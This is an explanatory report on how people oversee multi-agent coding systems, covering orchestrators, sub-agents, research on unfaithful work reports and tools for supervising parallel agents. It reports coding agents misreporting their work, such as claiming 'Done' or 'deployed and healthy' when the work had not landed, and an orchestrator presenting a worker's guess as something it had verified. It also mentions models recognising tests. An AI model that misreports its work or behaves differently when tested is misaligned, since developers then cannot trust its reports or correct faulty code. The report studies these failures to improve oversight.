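# Human oversight of multi-agent coding systems: auditing sub-agents and making an orchestrator skeptical of its workers

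## How a multi-agent coding system divides and returns work

A multi-agent coding system is a group of AI agents that share one programming job. One of them, the orchestrator, splits the job, assigns the parts to other agents and combines what they return. Human oversight means that a person can find out what the agents did and reject faulty work. This is difficult because the person mostly reads accounts of the work written by the agent that did it or the agent that assigned it.

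### Agents, harnesses and context windows

A coding agent is a large language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, finds the requests for action in that text, carries them out, adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model writes a message that contains no request. That last message is usually the agent's work report, its own account of what it did, checked and achieved. The harness also records every message, command and result, and this record is called the agent's trajectory. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two prominent coding agents.

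A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in word fragments called tokens. In March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the usual maximum was around 1,000,000 tokens, and that models often did better on benchmarks below 200,000. Programming quickly fills the window with search results, test logs and error messages, and OpenAI warns in *Subagents* that a session full of such output can become less reliable over time.

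One remedy is to delegate work to a sub-agent, or worker, which is an agent that does one assigned part of a job and reports back. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a sub-agent as an isolated instance of the model with its own context window. The main reason to use a worker is that the clutter stays in its window and only a summary comes back.

The orchestrator is the same kind of agent as its workers, with one more tool for starting other agents. According to Anthropic's documentation, a worker that the developer defines in Claude Code runs on the orchestrator's model by default. The orchestrator is therefore not necessarily a better judge of code than its workers. It differs from them in what its context window contains, which is the developer's request and the workers' reports.

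Programmers keep a project's files, and the history of changes to them, in a repository. A diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes. A branch is a separate line of changes that keeps unfinished work out of the main version. A worktree is an extra folder with its own copy of the files, which lets several agents edit one repository without overwriting each other's work. When the work on a branch is ready, its author opens a pull request, which is a request to merge the branch into the main version, with a description and the diff. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the project's code and compare the results with the expected ones. Continuous integration is a service that runs the test suite, and often other checks, on each pull request.

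### A refund function, from request to merge

In a hypothetical example, the developer of an online shop asks Claude Code to write a refund function. Staff must be able to refund all or part of an order, but never more than the customer paid. Earlier in the conversation, the developer mentioned that customers often return items one at a time.

At this point, the text in the orchestrator's context window is nearly the same as the text the developer sees. Neither includes the shop's existing payment code, so the orchestrator reads that code or sends a read-only worker to read it.

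Then the orchestrator divides the job. One worker gets the database table and the function that records a refund, another gets the refund form on the staff's order page, and a third gets the tests. Each starts with an almost empty context window. According to Anthropic, an ordinary sub-agent receives its assignment, the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the repository's state, but none of the earlier conversation. Whatever the developer said there reaches a worker only if the orchestrator writes it into the assignment. If the orchestrator leaves out the remark about items coming back one at a time, neither it nor the developer has any sign that something is missing. The orchestrator sees the three assignments in full, while the developer sees one line for each worker, with a name and a short task description.

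The workers now read and edit files and run commands. In Claude Code they do this in the background by default, and the orchestrator receives the results in a notification afterwards. The developer sees a status row for each worker and any request for permission to run a command, labelled with the worker's name. The database worker decides to compare each refund with the order's total. Neither the developer nor the orchestrator sees this decision, or the commands and errors around it, unless the developer opens that worker's transcript.

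The test worker may well start from what the other two wrote about their work. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, gives a real example in which Claude Code builds a bookmarks manager. One worker builds the data layer, a second builds the input rules, and each writes a report file. A third waits for both files, reads them and builds the interface that other programs call. A report can thus shape another worker's code before any person has read it.

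The orchestrator receives three reports. The database worker reports that the function rejects refunds above the order total, the interface worker reports that the form calls the function, and the test worker reports that all six tests pass. Claude Code scans each report for passages that imitate the harness's own messages and adds a header saying that the text comes from the worker and does not carry the developer's authority. Neither measure tests whether a report is true. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, before a fix in 2026 Claude sometimes reported results for a background sub-agent that had not finished. The developer reads the orchestrator's summary of the three reports in the main conversation, but neither the developer nor the orchestrator has yet seen the work behind them.

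The orchestrator gathers the changes on one branch and opens a pull request. Continuous integration runs the six tests, and they pass. The orchestrator receives that result but may not read the diff. The developer can see the description, the diff and the passing checks. Every sentence in the three reports was true, but one line of the diff contains a flaw. It compares each refund with the order's total instead of with what remains after earlier refunds, so two refunds of €60 on a €100 order both go through. The tests don't catch this because they try only single refunds.

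The developer approves, and the branch is merged into the shop's code. Even at this point, neither party has seen how the code was produced. The trajectories would show that the database worker never received the remark about separate returns. Claude Code stores them as separate transcript files and, by default, deletes them after 30 days.

### Who reports to whom

The refund job had an orchestrator between the developer and the workers. Many developers use several agents without an orchestrator, which makes oversight quite different.

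In the simpler arrangement, the developer runs several independent sessions and coordinates them. Around October 2025, Gergely Orosz's *New trend* described a growing number of engineers who started several agents at once on separate tasks. Willison at one point had six terminal windows open, each running the same upgrade instructions on a different repository. The sessions can also run on a provider's servers, so the developer can assign a task, leave, and return to a pull request. Either way, each agent reports directly to the developer, who can question the agent that did the work. This arrangement takes up the developer's attention. Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, told Orosz that he had cut back on parallel agents because "it's only so much my mind can review".

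In the other arrangement, an orchestrator runs sub-agents on the developer's behalf. Anthropic distinguishes the two by where results go. Independent sessions in its "agent view" report only to the developer, while sub-agents report to the conversation that started them. With sub-agents, the developer reads the orchestrator's account of each worker's account of what it did, and either account can leave something out.

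*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes one developer's move from the first arrangement to the second. Groth used to keep several sessions going and was the only connection between them, copying bug reports from one to another by hand. At the end of August 2026 he began using one orchestrator per project, which does no building itself and serves as his main point of contact. An issue (a written task in the repository) now states what a piece of work must achieve. One agent owns that outcome and works on its own branch in its own worktree, a fresh agent reviews the result, and the pull request merges after review and clearance. Groth, the only person at his company, counts 478 merged pull requests in two weeks for one of his apps and 662 in five days for another. His figures measure volume and give little indication of whether the code is good, but at that rate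 one person could hardly have read all of it closely.

Groth has also put another orchestrator above the project orchestrators, so he is three steps away from some of the work. Layers can form within a single session too, because Claude Code lets sub-agents start their own sub-agents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. In an interactive terminal session, only the top sub-agent's summary returns to that conversation.

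Some products sit between the two arrangements. In Claude Code's "agent teams", which are experimental and off by default, a lead agent assigns work to teammates, the teammates also message each other, and the developer can talk to any of them directly. The details change quickly. In March 2026 Osmani showed a lead rejecting a teammate's plan because it lacked a database step, but by October Anthropic described Claude Code as approving a teammate's plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts, but a developer who remembers the older behaviour would wrongly assume that the lead had reviewed the plan.

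### How common each arrangement is in late 2026

Sub-agents are now a common feature of coding tools. OpenAI made them generally available in Codex on 16 March 2026, after some weeks in preview, and Willison wrote that day that coding agents widely supported the pattern. Rosa Del Mar (2026), summarizing his post, lists Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Visual Studio Code and Cursor alongside Codex and Claude Code. The following comparison of the two best-known tools, Claude Code and Codex, is based on documentation that Anthropic and OpenAI published in autumn 2026.

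| | Claude Code | Codex on the developer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a sub-agent | The model delegates when a task fits a sub-agent's description, or the developer asks | The developer asks, or the project's instructions call for it |
| Built-in workers | Explore and Plan (both read-only), general-purpose, some small helpers | explorer (mainly reading), worker (implementation and fixes), default |
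| What comes back | Each worker's final report, to the main conversation | One combined response, once all the results are in |
| Where the developer can look | A panel of running workers, and each worker's transcript | A list of workers, and each worker's thread |
| Requests for permission | In the main session, with the worker's name | In the command line, over whatever thread is open, with a label for the source |
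| Default limits | 20 workers at once, three layers deep | A limit on open threads, which Codex chooses if the developer does not |

The first row matters most for oversight. A Codex user generally knows that sub-agents are running, because the user asked for them directly or in written instructions, though in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's hosted product, the Ultra setting lets the model delegate without being asked. A Claude Code user can be in the second arrangement without having chosen it. OpenAI advises developers to start with tasks that mostly involve reading, such as exploration and testing, and to take more care when several agents edit code at the same time, because their changes can conflict.

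It is less clear how many people work in each way. In May, Stack Overflow reported in *Agents on a leash* (2026) that 59% of respondents used agents at work, up from 31% in its 2025 survey. A chart from that survey, which traeai reposted, shows that 68% worked with a single agent, 17% with multiple specialized agents and 16% with multiple overlapping or coordinated ones. Respondents with several agents also used them more often, with 85% of the specialized group and 77% of the coordinated group using them daily, compared with 54% of those with a single agent.

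About a third of respondents said in spring 2026 that they ran more than one agent. The survey doesn't separate developers who coordinate the agents themselves from those who leave that to an orchestrator, and someone whose one Claude Code session starts sub-agents in the background might reasonably have answered "single agent". The survey also predates the summer update to the Codex app that prompted Groth's move, which let one session start others and send them messages. Developers probably use orchestrators more than the chart suggests, though no available figure for late 2026 shows how much more.

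Developers who work this way are two steps from the code, so they need to know how to audit the workers: which records to open, which changes to read, and which claims to check some other way. They also need to know whether the orchestrator, which reads the workers' reports first, can do part of that auditing. To do so, it would have to be skeptical, meaning that it accepts a worker's claim only when evidence other than the worker's word supports it, and changes course when the evidence contradicts it. An orchestrator that voices doubts about the refund function but opens the pull request anyway does not meet that standard.

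## How sub-agents' reports go wrong

In the refund example, every sentence in the workers' reports was true, but the flaw lay in something nobody mentioned. Many other reports contain claims that the agent's own trajectory contradicts or does not support. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied such claims by comparing agents' reports with records of their actions. The study covers coding agents in general, so applying it to sub-agents takes some caution.

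### Finding claims that agents later withdrew

The study draws on SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathers these sessions from public GitHub repositories. Developers take part by installing a tool that logs their prompts, the agent's replies and its tool calls. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions.

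In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions from SWE-chat and a second source for moments when a developer objected to the agent's actions. A language model extracted and labelled these episodes, and the researchers checked samples by hand. Of 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work, typically by announcing success too early. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while objections overall became rarer. However, the rise was not statistically significant when the researchers analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately.

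Yang and colleagues began with 1,221 of these misreporting annotations. They kept a case only if the developer challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the fault. In one such case, a program failed because its database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them and wrote that the change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at the routine again only after the developer challenged the claim. It found that the routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, so the edit had created no tables.

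This filter left 395 claims from 297 cases. The researchers set aside 56 of the claims because they couldn't tell from the logs what state the work had actually been in. Two researchers independently classified the remaining 339 and agreed fairly well, with an average Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.757.

The developer's challenge and the agent's admission make it fairly certain that something was wrong with each claim. But the collection leaves out false claims that no developer noticed or that the agent kept defending, so the proportions below describe only those that developers caught and agents admitted.

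### Four categories and eleven subtypes

The table gives the number of claims in each subtype, with an example of each. The numbers add up to slightly more than 339 because some claims have several labels.

| Category | Subtype | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (45 claims, 13.3%) | Wrong quantities | 11 | The agent reported 14 pending to-do files when there were 10 |
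| | Wrong account of actions | 13 | The agent listed a chart button among seven places with a new tooltip, but the button never displayed it |
| | Wrong check results | 21 | The agent cut a code checker's output down to one summary line and reported "All clean" |
| Misattributed evidence (28 claims, 8.3%) | Wrong source | 3 | The agent traced some page markup to the wrong component |
| | Wrong object | 13 | The agent edited a list on the settings page and credited the change to a separate card |
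| | Wrong version | 12 | The agent reported a fix as part of a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |
| Overstated task success (235 claims, 69.3%) | Incomplete work reported as complete | 110 | The agent reported all changes in place while two controls on the page still used the old text fields |
| | Conditions not handled | 71 | The agent raised a default limit from 100 to 20,000 search results, but the page went on requesting 100 |
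| | Intermediate result taken as proof | 56 | The agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and promised a normal start, but the plugin hung |
| Faulty technical explanations (42 claims, 12.4%) | Unsupported cause | 25 | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating it |
| | Incorrect rule | 17 | The agent claimed that a tool prints no closing message in trial runs, and the developer produced a trial run that printed one |

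Overstated success is more than five times as common as any other category, probably in part because completion claims are so broad. "All changes are in place" covers everything the developer asked for, while the evidence behind it usually covers only what the agent happened to try. In the case of the two controls, the agent had updated one form and the server code, and the project built without errors. The successful build showed that the code compiled, but not that the agent had found every control on the page.

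The way the cases came to light also makes this category look more common. A developer who tries a new feature and sees it fail will object, but few developers recount the items in a to-do file or test an explanation of why something broke. A random sample of false claims might contain a larger share of wrong counts and wrong causes.

Tang and colleagues suggest, as a third reason, that training may reward code that passes tests and answers that sound finished, because honest reporting is harder to measure. This explanation would fit the pattern, but neither study tested it.

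Some cautiously worded claims still went beyond their evidence. In the plugin case, the agent wrote that the plugin "should start normally" and invited the developer to try again. The only test had run for 19 milliseconds against a stand-in client and never contacted the services the plugin needs in real use. An orchestrator that checks reports for doubtful phrasing would have noticed the "should", but it would not have learned which part remained untested.

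### Two false reports of real work

In many of these cases, the agent had done most of what it described. Two of them show how an agent can do real work and still give a false report, and why the usual signs of success didn't reveal this.

The first concerns a pull request from an outside contributor. Outside contributors normally work in a fork, a personal copy of the repository, and the pull request follows one branch in that fork. This one conflicted with the main version, and the agent's job was to resolve the conflicts.

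The agent merged the two sets of changes, committed the result, and ran the relevant tests, all 225 of which passed. It then pushed the commit to GitHub and reported "Done." The push succeeded, but it created a new branch in the main repository. The pull request was still tracking the branch in the contributor's fork, which had not been updated.

The developer saw the same conflicts in the pull request as before and questioned the agent's report. The agent checked which commit the pull request pointed to and tried another upload under the pull request's branch name, but nothing changed. It eventually found that it had been uploading to the wrong repository, so it connected to the fork and pushed the commit there. A final check showed that the pull request pointed to the new commit and had no conflicts.

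The 225 tests had run on the files in the agent's working folder. They gave good evidence that the merged code worked, but they didn't check where it went. Looking at the pull request exposed the problem, which rerunning the tests or adding more would not have done.

In the second case, the agent fixed a fault in a live service, pushed the fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The deployment system had confirmed a healthy release, but the confirmation was for an older commit. Later checks found that the new build had not yet started and the old process was still running and answering normally.

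Here the agent already had enough evidence to disprove its claim, because the commit in the confirmation differed from the one it had just pushed. In the pull request case, every result the agent had seen was a success, and finding the fault required a check it hadn't run. An evaluator therefore needs more than the worker's list of successful steps, and sometimes more than the worker's whole trajectory.

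### How often it happens and what it costs

A collection of admitted faults cannot show how common unfaithful claims are, so Yang and colleagues drew 500 random SWE-chat sessions and took at most one report from each. Removing unsuitable reports left 435. One researcher compared each report with the trajectory before it, and another verified the judgments. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it identifiably went beyond them. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

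By that standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The sampling error is about 4.5 percentage points in either direction. The labels are a larger source of uncertainty, because the second researcher checked existing labels instead of assigning new ones independently. The total also includes reports with some claims the researchers couldn't settle, so they may have missed a few faulty reports.

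The figure means that a developer who reads reports like these without checking them will often believe something untrue about the work. It doesn't measure harm, because a wrong number of to-do files makes a report unfaithful just as a missing deployment does. A developer who read all 162 reports might have accepted the code that many of them described without regretting it.

After a developer challenged a claim, resolving the admitted cases took a median of three further user turns and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent activity. A few long cases raised the means to 4.29 turns and 12.71 minutes. In the slowest tenth, the agent was active for more than 32 minutes. The median case involved 19 tool calls.

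These times leave out the pauses before each of the developer's messages, so they miss most of the developer's reading and thinking, as well as the time spent discovering the fault. They also include repair work that the false statement didn't cause, since the commit had to reach the contributor's fork whatever the agent had reported.

Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, against 17.90% in a comparison sample. The rate was still 30.71% without the first challenges. Some of that dissatisfaction must have been about software that still didn't work, and the study cannot separate it from dissatisfaction with the reports.

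### FaithDetector

The same researchers built FaithDetector, a program that automatically looks for unfaithful claims. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the complete report and the trajectory that came before it. The model picks out the checkable statements and compares each with the records, using the four categories as a guide. It then returns a judgment on each claim, with the evidence and a reason. The model is not given anything that happened after the report, so it cannot simply repeat a developer's later complaint.

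The baseline gave the same model the same material and a single request to find any unfaithful claims in the report. Both methods ran on the randomly sampled reports, and the comparison covers 2,356 claims from 409 of them. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages that Yang and colleagues published.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, of 484 | 421 (86.98%) | 289 (59.71%) |
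| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines missed claims and false alarms in one score, giving equal weight to unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector's lead of 12.64 points (95% confidence interval 9.71 to 15.49) is well beyond chance. About one claim in five was unfaithful, and reports averaged nearly six checkable claims.

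In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the saved code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, while the baseline found nothing clearly wrong with the report.

FaithDetector raised about one false alarm for every ten reports. In one case, an agent ran a standard command that installs JavaScript packages and normally creates a file listing their exact versions, then reported that the command had created the file. The trajectory showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded. The researchers and the baseline accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never looked for the file afterwards. A developer might want a check that strict, since looking for one file takes a second, but an orchestrator that sent work back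 for every such gap would spend a lot of time confirming true claims.

The 93% figure calls for some caution because it was measured against the researchers' own labels, and they acknowledge that those labels and the detector may share mistakes. The detector's instructions also differed from the baseline's in more than the list of categories, so the result doesn't show how much the categories helped. Nor does the study show that developers make better decisions when they see the warnings.

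FaithDetector also checks only what an agent wrote, so even a perfectly accurate version would miss what the agent left out. FaithDetector would have passed the refund function, since none of the three reports mentioned repeated refunds.

### From one agent's report to an orchestrator's

Developers had to opt in and publish their logs, so the data come from early adopters working in public repositories. Companies with private code, stricter permissions and formal release procedures might see different rates. The data also come mostly from one family of models. About 69% of the September version of SWE-chat that Baumann and colleagues describe came from Claude Code, and Claude models wrote 94.9% of the labelled responses in the part that Tang and colleagues used. Sessions whose results the developer threw away may have left no log.

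None of the figures is specific to sub-agents. Tang and colleagues counted sub-agents' output as part of the turns of the agent that started them, and Yang and colleagues left reports between agents to future research. Sub-agents were probably still common in these sessions. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent delegated at least one task in 48% of Claude Code sessions, so many of the reports that developers read must have rested partly on what a sub-agent wrote.

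A worker's report could be better or worse than the ones in the study. A worker has a smaller job and a shorter history to summarize, which should leave less room for error. But every admitted case in the study came to light because a developer objected, often after trying the result, and the first reader of a worker's report is another model. If workers' reports were unfaithful at the study's 37% rate, independently of each other, an orchestrator with three reports, as in the refund job, would receive at least one unfaithful report about 75% of the time. That figure gives only a sense of scale, because workers on one job share a model and often a misunderstanding, so their faults probably cluster.

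The orchestrator can also misstate a worker's accurate report. In the case of the silent audio player, a worker suggested as a possible cause that one component might not be receiving sound, but the orchestrator's final report stated as fact that the component's output carried no audio.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released with the model in May, describes a similar failure in more detail. It is one of several that Anthropic's staff flagged in about 5,600 sessions with the model. A researcher wanted to know which model had written a set of transcripts. The accompanying notes named Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researcher had doubts and told Claude to send a sub-agent to investigate a particular run. The sub-agent couldn't settle the question from that run, so it suggested Opus 4.7 and made clear that this was a guess. Claude then checked some side facts and told the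 researcher that it had itself verified that Opus 4.7 was the source. A colleague later confirmed that the notes had been right.

Claude, the orchestrator, seemed to doubt its worker. In its reasoning, it planned to spot-check the important facts before relying on them. But it checked the wrong ones, dropped the worker's caveat and ended up more certain than the worker had been.

In another of these sessions, a user asked Claude to watch several pull requests and fix any failing checks. Claude repeatedly wrote that it was "babysitting" them, but the sub-agents it had started for this kept ending after a single exchange. Claude had taken an agent's start as proof that it was still watching. The user found the failures by looking. Claude wrote itself a rule about this mistake and then broke it, and more than 1,200 turns after first admitting the problem, it conceded that once again nothing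 was running. Claude had relied on an assumption because it had no current report, not because a sub-agent had sent a false one.

### Anthropic's own measurements

The Anthropic card also includes a laboratory test closely related to honest work reporting. The testers give the model the transcript of a coding job that partly failed. For example, some tests don't pass, a feature is missing, or the agent made a design decision without approval. A user message then asks for a summary, as a status report or a pull request description. Some versions of the message are neutral and others begin with praise. The summary counts as misleading if it leaves out the important failure.

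Claude Opus 4.8 left it out 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and more capable model. Anthropic calls this a five-fold reduction, though the figures give a ratio of more than seven. In a related test, where the model analyses data with planted errors, Opus 4.8 never reported a false number.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) scores false completion claims but doesn't list the summary test among its honesty measurements. The score comes from an automated audit of about 3,200 simulated investigations per model, and Opus 5 did about as well as the other recent Claude models, or better. The audit rates behaviour on a scale up to ten, so it is useful for comparing models but doesn't give a share of reports that a developer could compare with the 37% figure.

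The 3.7% and 37.24% figures count different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the problem has almost gone away or that Anthropic's test is worthless. Anthropic's testers put a failure into the transcript, where the model can see it, and count the summaries that hide it. Yang and colleagues count any claim that goes beyond its evidence. In the pull request case, the merge, the tests and the upload had all succeeded, so there was no visible failure to disclose, and a model with a perfect score on Anthropic's test could still have written "Done."

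The test transcripts are also shorter than many real sessions, and the model being tested didn't produce the work it summarizes and has no other task. Anthropic describes its tests of this kind as "toy" evaluations and says they are less predictive of long sessions, where these failures are most likely. The babysitting session ran to more than 2,700 turns.

Some of the gap may be real progress. The admitted cases come from sessions recorded by April 2026, before Opus 4.8 existed, and an improvement as large as Anthropic reports could well lower the field rate. The examples from the 5,600 sessions show that Opus 4.8 still makes false claims in real use, but they were selected as failures, so they can't show how often this happens.

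Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Opus 5 before its release, reported in the Anthropic card that the model could reliably tell the institute's tests from real use when asked to. Without prompting, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs in one setting and 2.8% in another. Those tests were designed to detect sabotage of safety research, so they don't show that any model wrote more honest code summaries because it suspected a test. A more direct way to find out would be to compare a current model's reports with its trajectories in real sessions, as Yang and colleagues did, and run the laboratory test on the same model.

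## How developers supervise several agents while they run

A developer who relies on an agent's work report finds faults only after the work is done, if at all. Supervising agents while they run lets the developer catch some faults earlier and stop a harmful action before it happens. To do this, the developer has to know what each agent is doing, notice when one is stuck or off course, and decide which requests to approve.

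*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) gives the most detailed account of this work, based on interviews in June with 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft Research. All of them regularly ran several coding sessions at once, and the interviewers asked each to walk through a real project. Most ran two to four sessions at a time, and eight typically ran three. The most anyone had run on their own machine was eight, though one person had also spread small, separate issues over 20 sessions in the cloud. They ran sessions in parallel mainly to fill the time they would otherwise spend waiting for a single agent. They estimated that they did 45% of their coding this way and 49% with one session at a time.

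Long and colleagues grouped the interviewees' work into five practices (planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging) and named the framework PILOT. The sessions were independent and reported directly to the developer, so the interviewees did the coordination themselves that an orchestrator would otherwise do. Half of them were PhD interns, so a company's product team might work differently.

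### Planning and isolating the work

Before starting any agents, the interviewees broke a large goal into tasks that could run in parallel. They commonly picked one task to follow closely and others to look at later. Then they wrote down what each agent would need, such as the relevant files, the preferred approach, the constraints and the success criteria. Nine of them had turned some of this into reusable instructions.

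A good plan keeps an agent from starting on a wrong guess and limits the number of sessions to what one person can follow. A plan fails when the developer misjudges how the tasks depend on each other or leaves out something an agent needs, such as the remark about separate returns in the refund example.

Isolating means keeping agents from interfering with each other's work. Eleven of the 14 interviewees split the work so that no two agents would touch the same output, and many also used branches or worktrees. An agent's half-finished change in one worktree can't break the tests another agent is running in a different one. Each worktree also holds only one agent's changes, which helps with auditing because the developer can tell which agent made them. Two interviewees were more cautious and ran parallel agents only on separate projects. Another set no boundaries and resolved the conflicts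 afterwards.

One developer found that reconciling agents' overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Worktrees only postpone such conflicts until the branches merge. Git, the usual software for tracking versions, flags a conflict when two branches change the same part of a file, but it doesn't detect that one worker's refund form sends an amount in euros while another worker's function expects cents. Worktrees also separate only files, so two agents in different worktrees can still write to the same test database or call the same live service. Preventing that takes restricted permissions or a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach).

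### Logging, observing and triaging

A developer who switches between three sessions soon loses track of them. One interviewee returned to a window and could neither remember nor find what they had told the agent to do there. Seven of the 14 interviewees therefore kept text files of decisions, attempts and remaining work. They read these files when they came back to their work, and gave them to the next session as context.

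The value of such a log as evidence depends on who writes it. A log written by the agent can be unfaithful in the same ways as its other work reports. One interviewee read many of these files and added, "I'm not looking at code." The harness's own record of the session doesn't have this weakness, but it is long. Another interviewee found long logs overwhelming and asked the agents for summaries, which can be unfaithful too.

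Developers can't read everything that several agents produce. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents generate 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an adult reads about five. Developers therefore glance at signs of activity instead. Ten of the 14 interviewees arranged their screens so they could see the status of every session at once. Some tiled up to four sessions side by side, and others watched the spinners in their terminal tabs. The other four interviewees gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Both arrangements help developers notice that an agent has stopped, but people still missed updates when they were absorbed in something else. Smaller windows also showed less of the work itself.

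Triaging means choosing which session to attend to next. The interviewees based this choice on whether an agent had finished, asked a question, hit an error, or taken much longer than it should. For instance, a deployment that normally takes two or three minutes was worth checking after ten. Acting on these signals keeps agents from sitting idle. The interviewees were most likely to miss questions and errors, and they sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

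A worse problem with these signals is that an agent on the wrong track may give none of them until it finishes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they intervene while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer requested (51%). An agent can do all of this while its spinner turns and its tests pass, so the developer has to look at what it is writing.

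### The ParallelPilot experiment

Long and colleagues then built the five practices into a tool, ParallelPilot, which runs alongside a developer's usual editor and terminals. On its planning page, a model looks for tasks that depend on each other or edit the same file, and proposes which agent should do each task and in what order. A logger saves the full record of each session, and a model condenses it into a memory file and one-line summaries. A dashboard shows a card for each task, and the card blinks when the agent asks a question, hits an error or becomes inactive. When an agent reports that it has finished, the dashboard prompts the developer to check the result before moving the card to "Done".

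In August, 16 people from the same company tried the tool. All had run parallel sessions before, but 15 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. In this within-subjects experiment, each person worked both with and without the tool, and the researchers compared the two results. Participants had 20 minutes for each of two projects, a dating app and a shopping app, and each project had six tickets (written tasks with requirements). The researchers varied which project came with the tool and which condition came first.

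They also chose tickets that would need coordination. In each project, two tickets changed the same file, one ticket depended on another, and two could be done independently. One ticket also required a product decision. Without ParallelPilot, participants used GitHub Copilot and could still plan with it, open several sessions, create worktrees and take notes.

| Average per participant, unless noted | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
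|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Minutes on task | 16.33 | 13.76 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Tracking the agents took mental effort" (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| "I noticed when an agent finished, stalled or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| "I felt in control" (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
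| "My interventions redirected the agent" (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| "I trusted the output" (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.69 |

The table paraphrases the survey statements. Participants completed 63% more tickets per minute with the tool and ran about one more agent at once at their peak. Fourteen of the 16 preferred it. The last three rows show no statistically significant change, and confidence in correcting an agent or in delegating without watching closely did not change significantly either.

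The productivity gain is probably real for tasks like these, but it is weak evidence about quality. The researchers compared recordings with the code to confirm that each reported ticket matched an implemented change, a fairly light check, and participants didn't have to review or merge anything. Those using ParallelPilot also watched a five-minute video introducing the PILOT framework, so part of the gain may come from the video's advice rather than the software. Six of the eight people who used the tool first said they later applied what they had learned to the round without it.

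With 16 participants, the experiment can't rule out a modest improvement in control. But the rating for noticing when an agent needed attention rose by 2.56 points and the rating for control by only 0.38, so ParallelPilot helped far more with noticing than with control. The interviews suggest two reasons. A blinking card shows the developer where to look, but working out what the agent got wrong and how to correct it still requires reading the implementation. The tool also removed chores that had kept people familiar with the work. One participant described this as "giving up my internal representation", and another became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect deeply. Asked which condition made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

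At the average rates in the table, a ticket was finished about every two and a quarter minutes with the tool, compared with every three and two-thirds without it. A developer auditing each ticket as it came in would therefore have less time for each one, and no better means of judging the code. A "completed" card shows only that the agent reported completion. The cards are best used as a list of things to check, with quick access from each card to the diff, the test output and the commit. A developer who adds a fourth agent also needs to allow time to check its work.

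With an orchestrator, the developer does even less of the tracking. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners about how they understand and control their agents. One said of sub-agents' activity and instructions, "honestly, you can't really perceive that". Claude Code and Codex both let the developer open a worker's session, so the information is often available, but a developer reading the orchestrator's summary has little reason to look.

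### Approving individual actions

Most coding agents also stop to ask for permission before certain actions, such as running a command, installing a package or deleting a file. The developer then has to judge an action that hasn't happened yet and may never show up in the diff, such as reading a password file, which changes no code. With several workers, the requests come from tasks the developer may not have been following.

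Wu and colleagues' survey gives the best recent picture of how developers supervise several agents while they run. They recruited respondents in August and September 2026 through LinkedIn, referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspected bots and people who answered implausibly fast. Almost two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States, half used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code.

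The researchers asked how often respondents approved each of seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% did so often. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Yet 63% reported requiring approval or warnings before risky actions, so at least a quarter of the sample must both require these checks and often approve some type of action without close review.

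Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code were not clearly more careful about approving agents' actions. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. That difference could easily be chance, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate real difference. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so a developer can review the finished code thoroughly and still have little idea which commands produced it.

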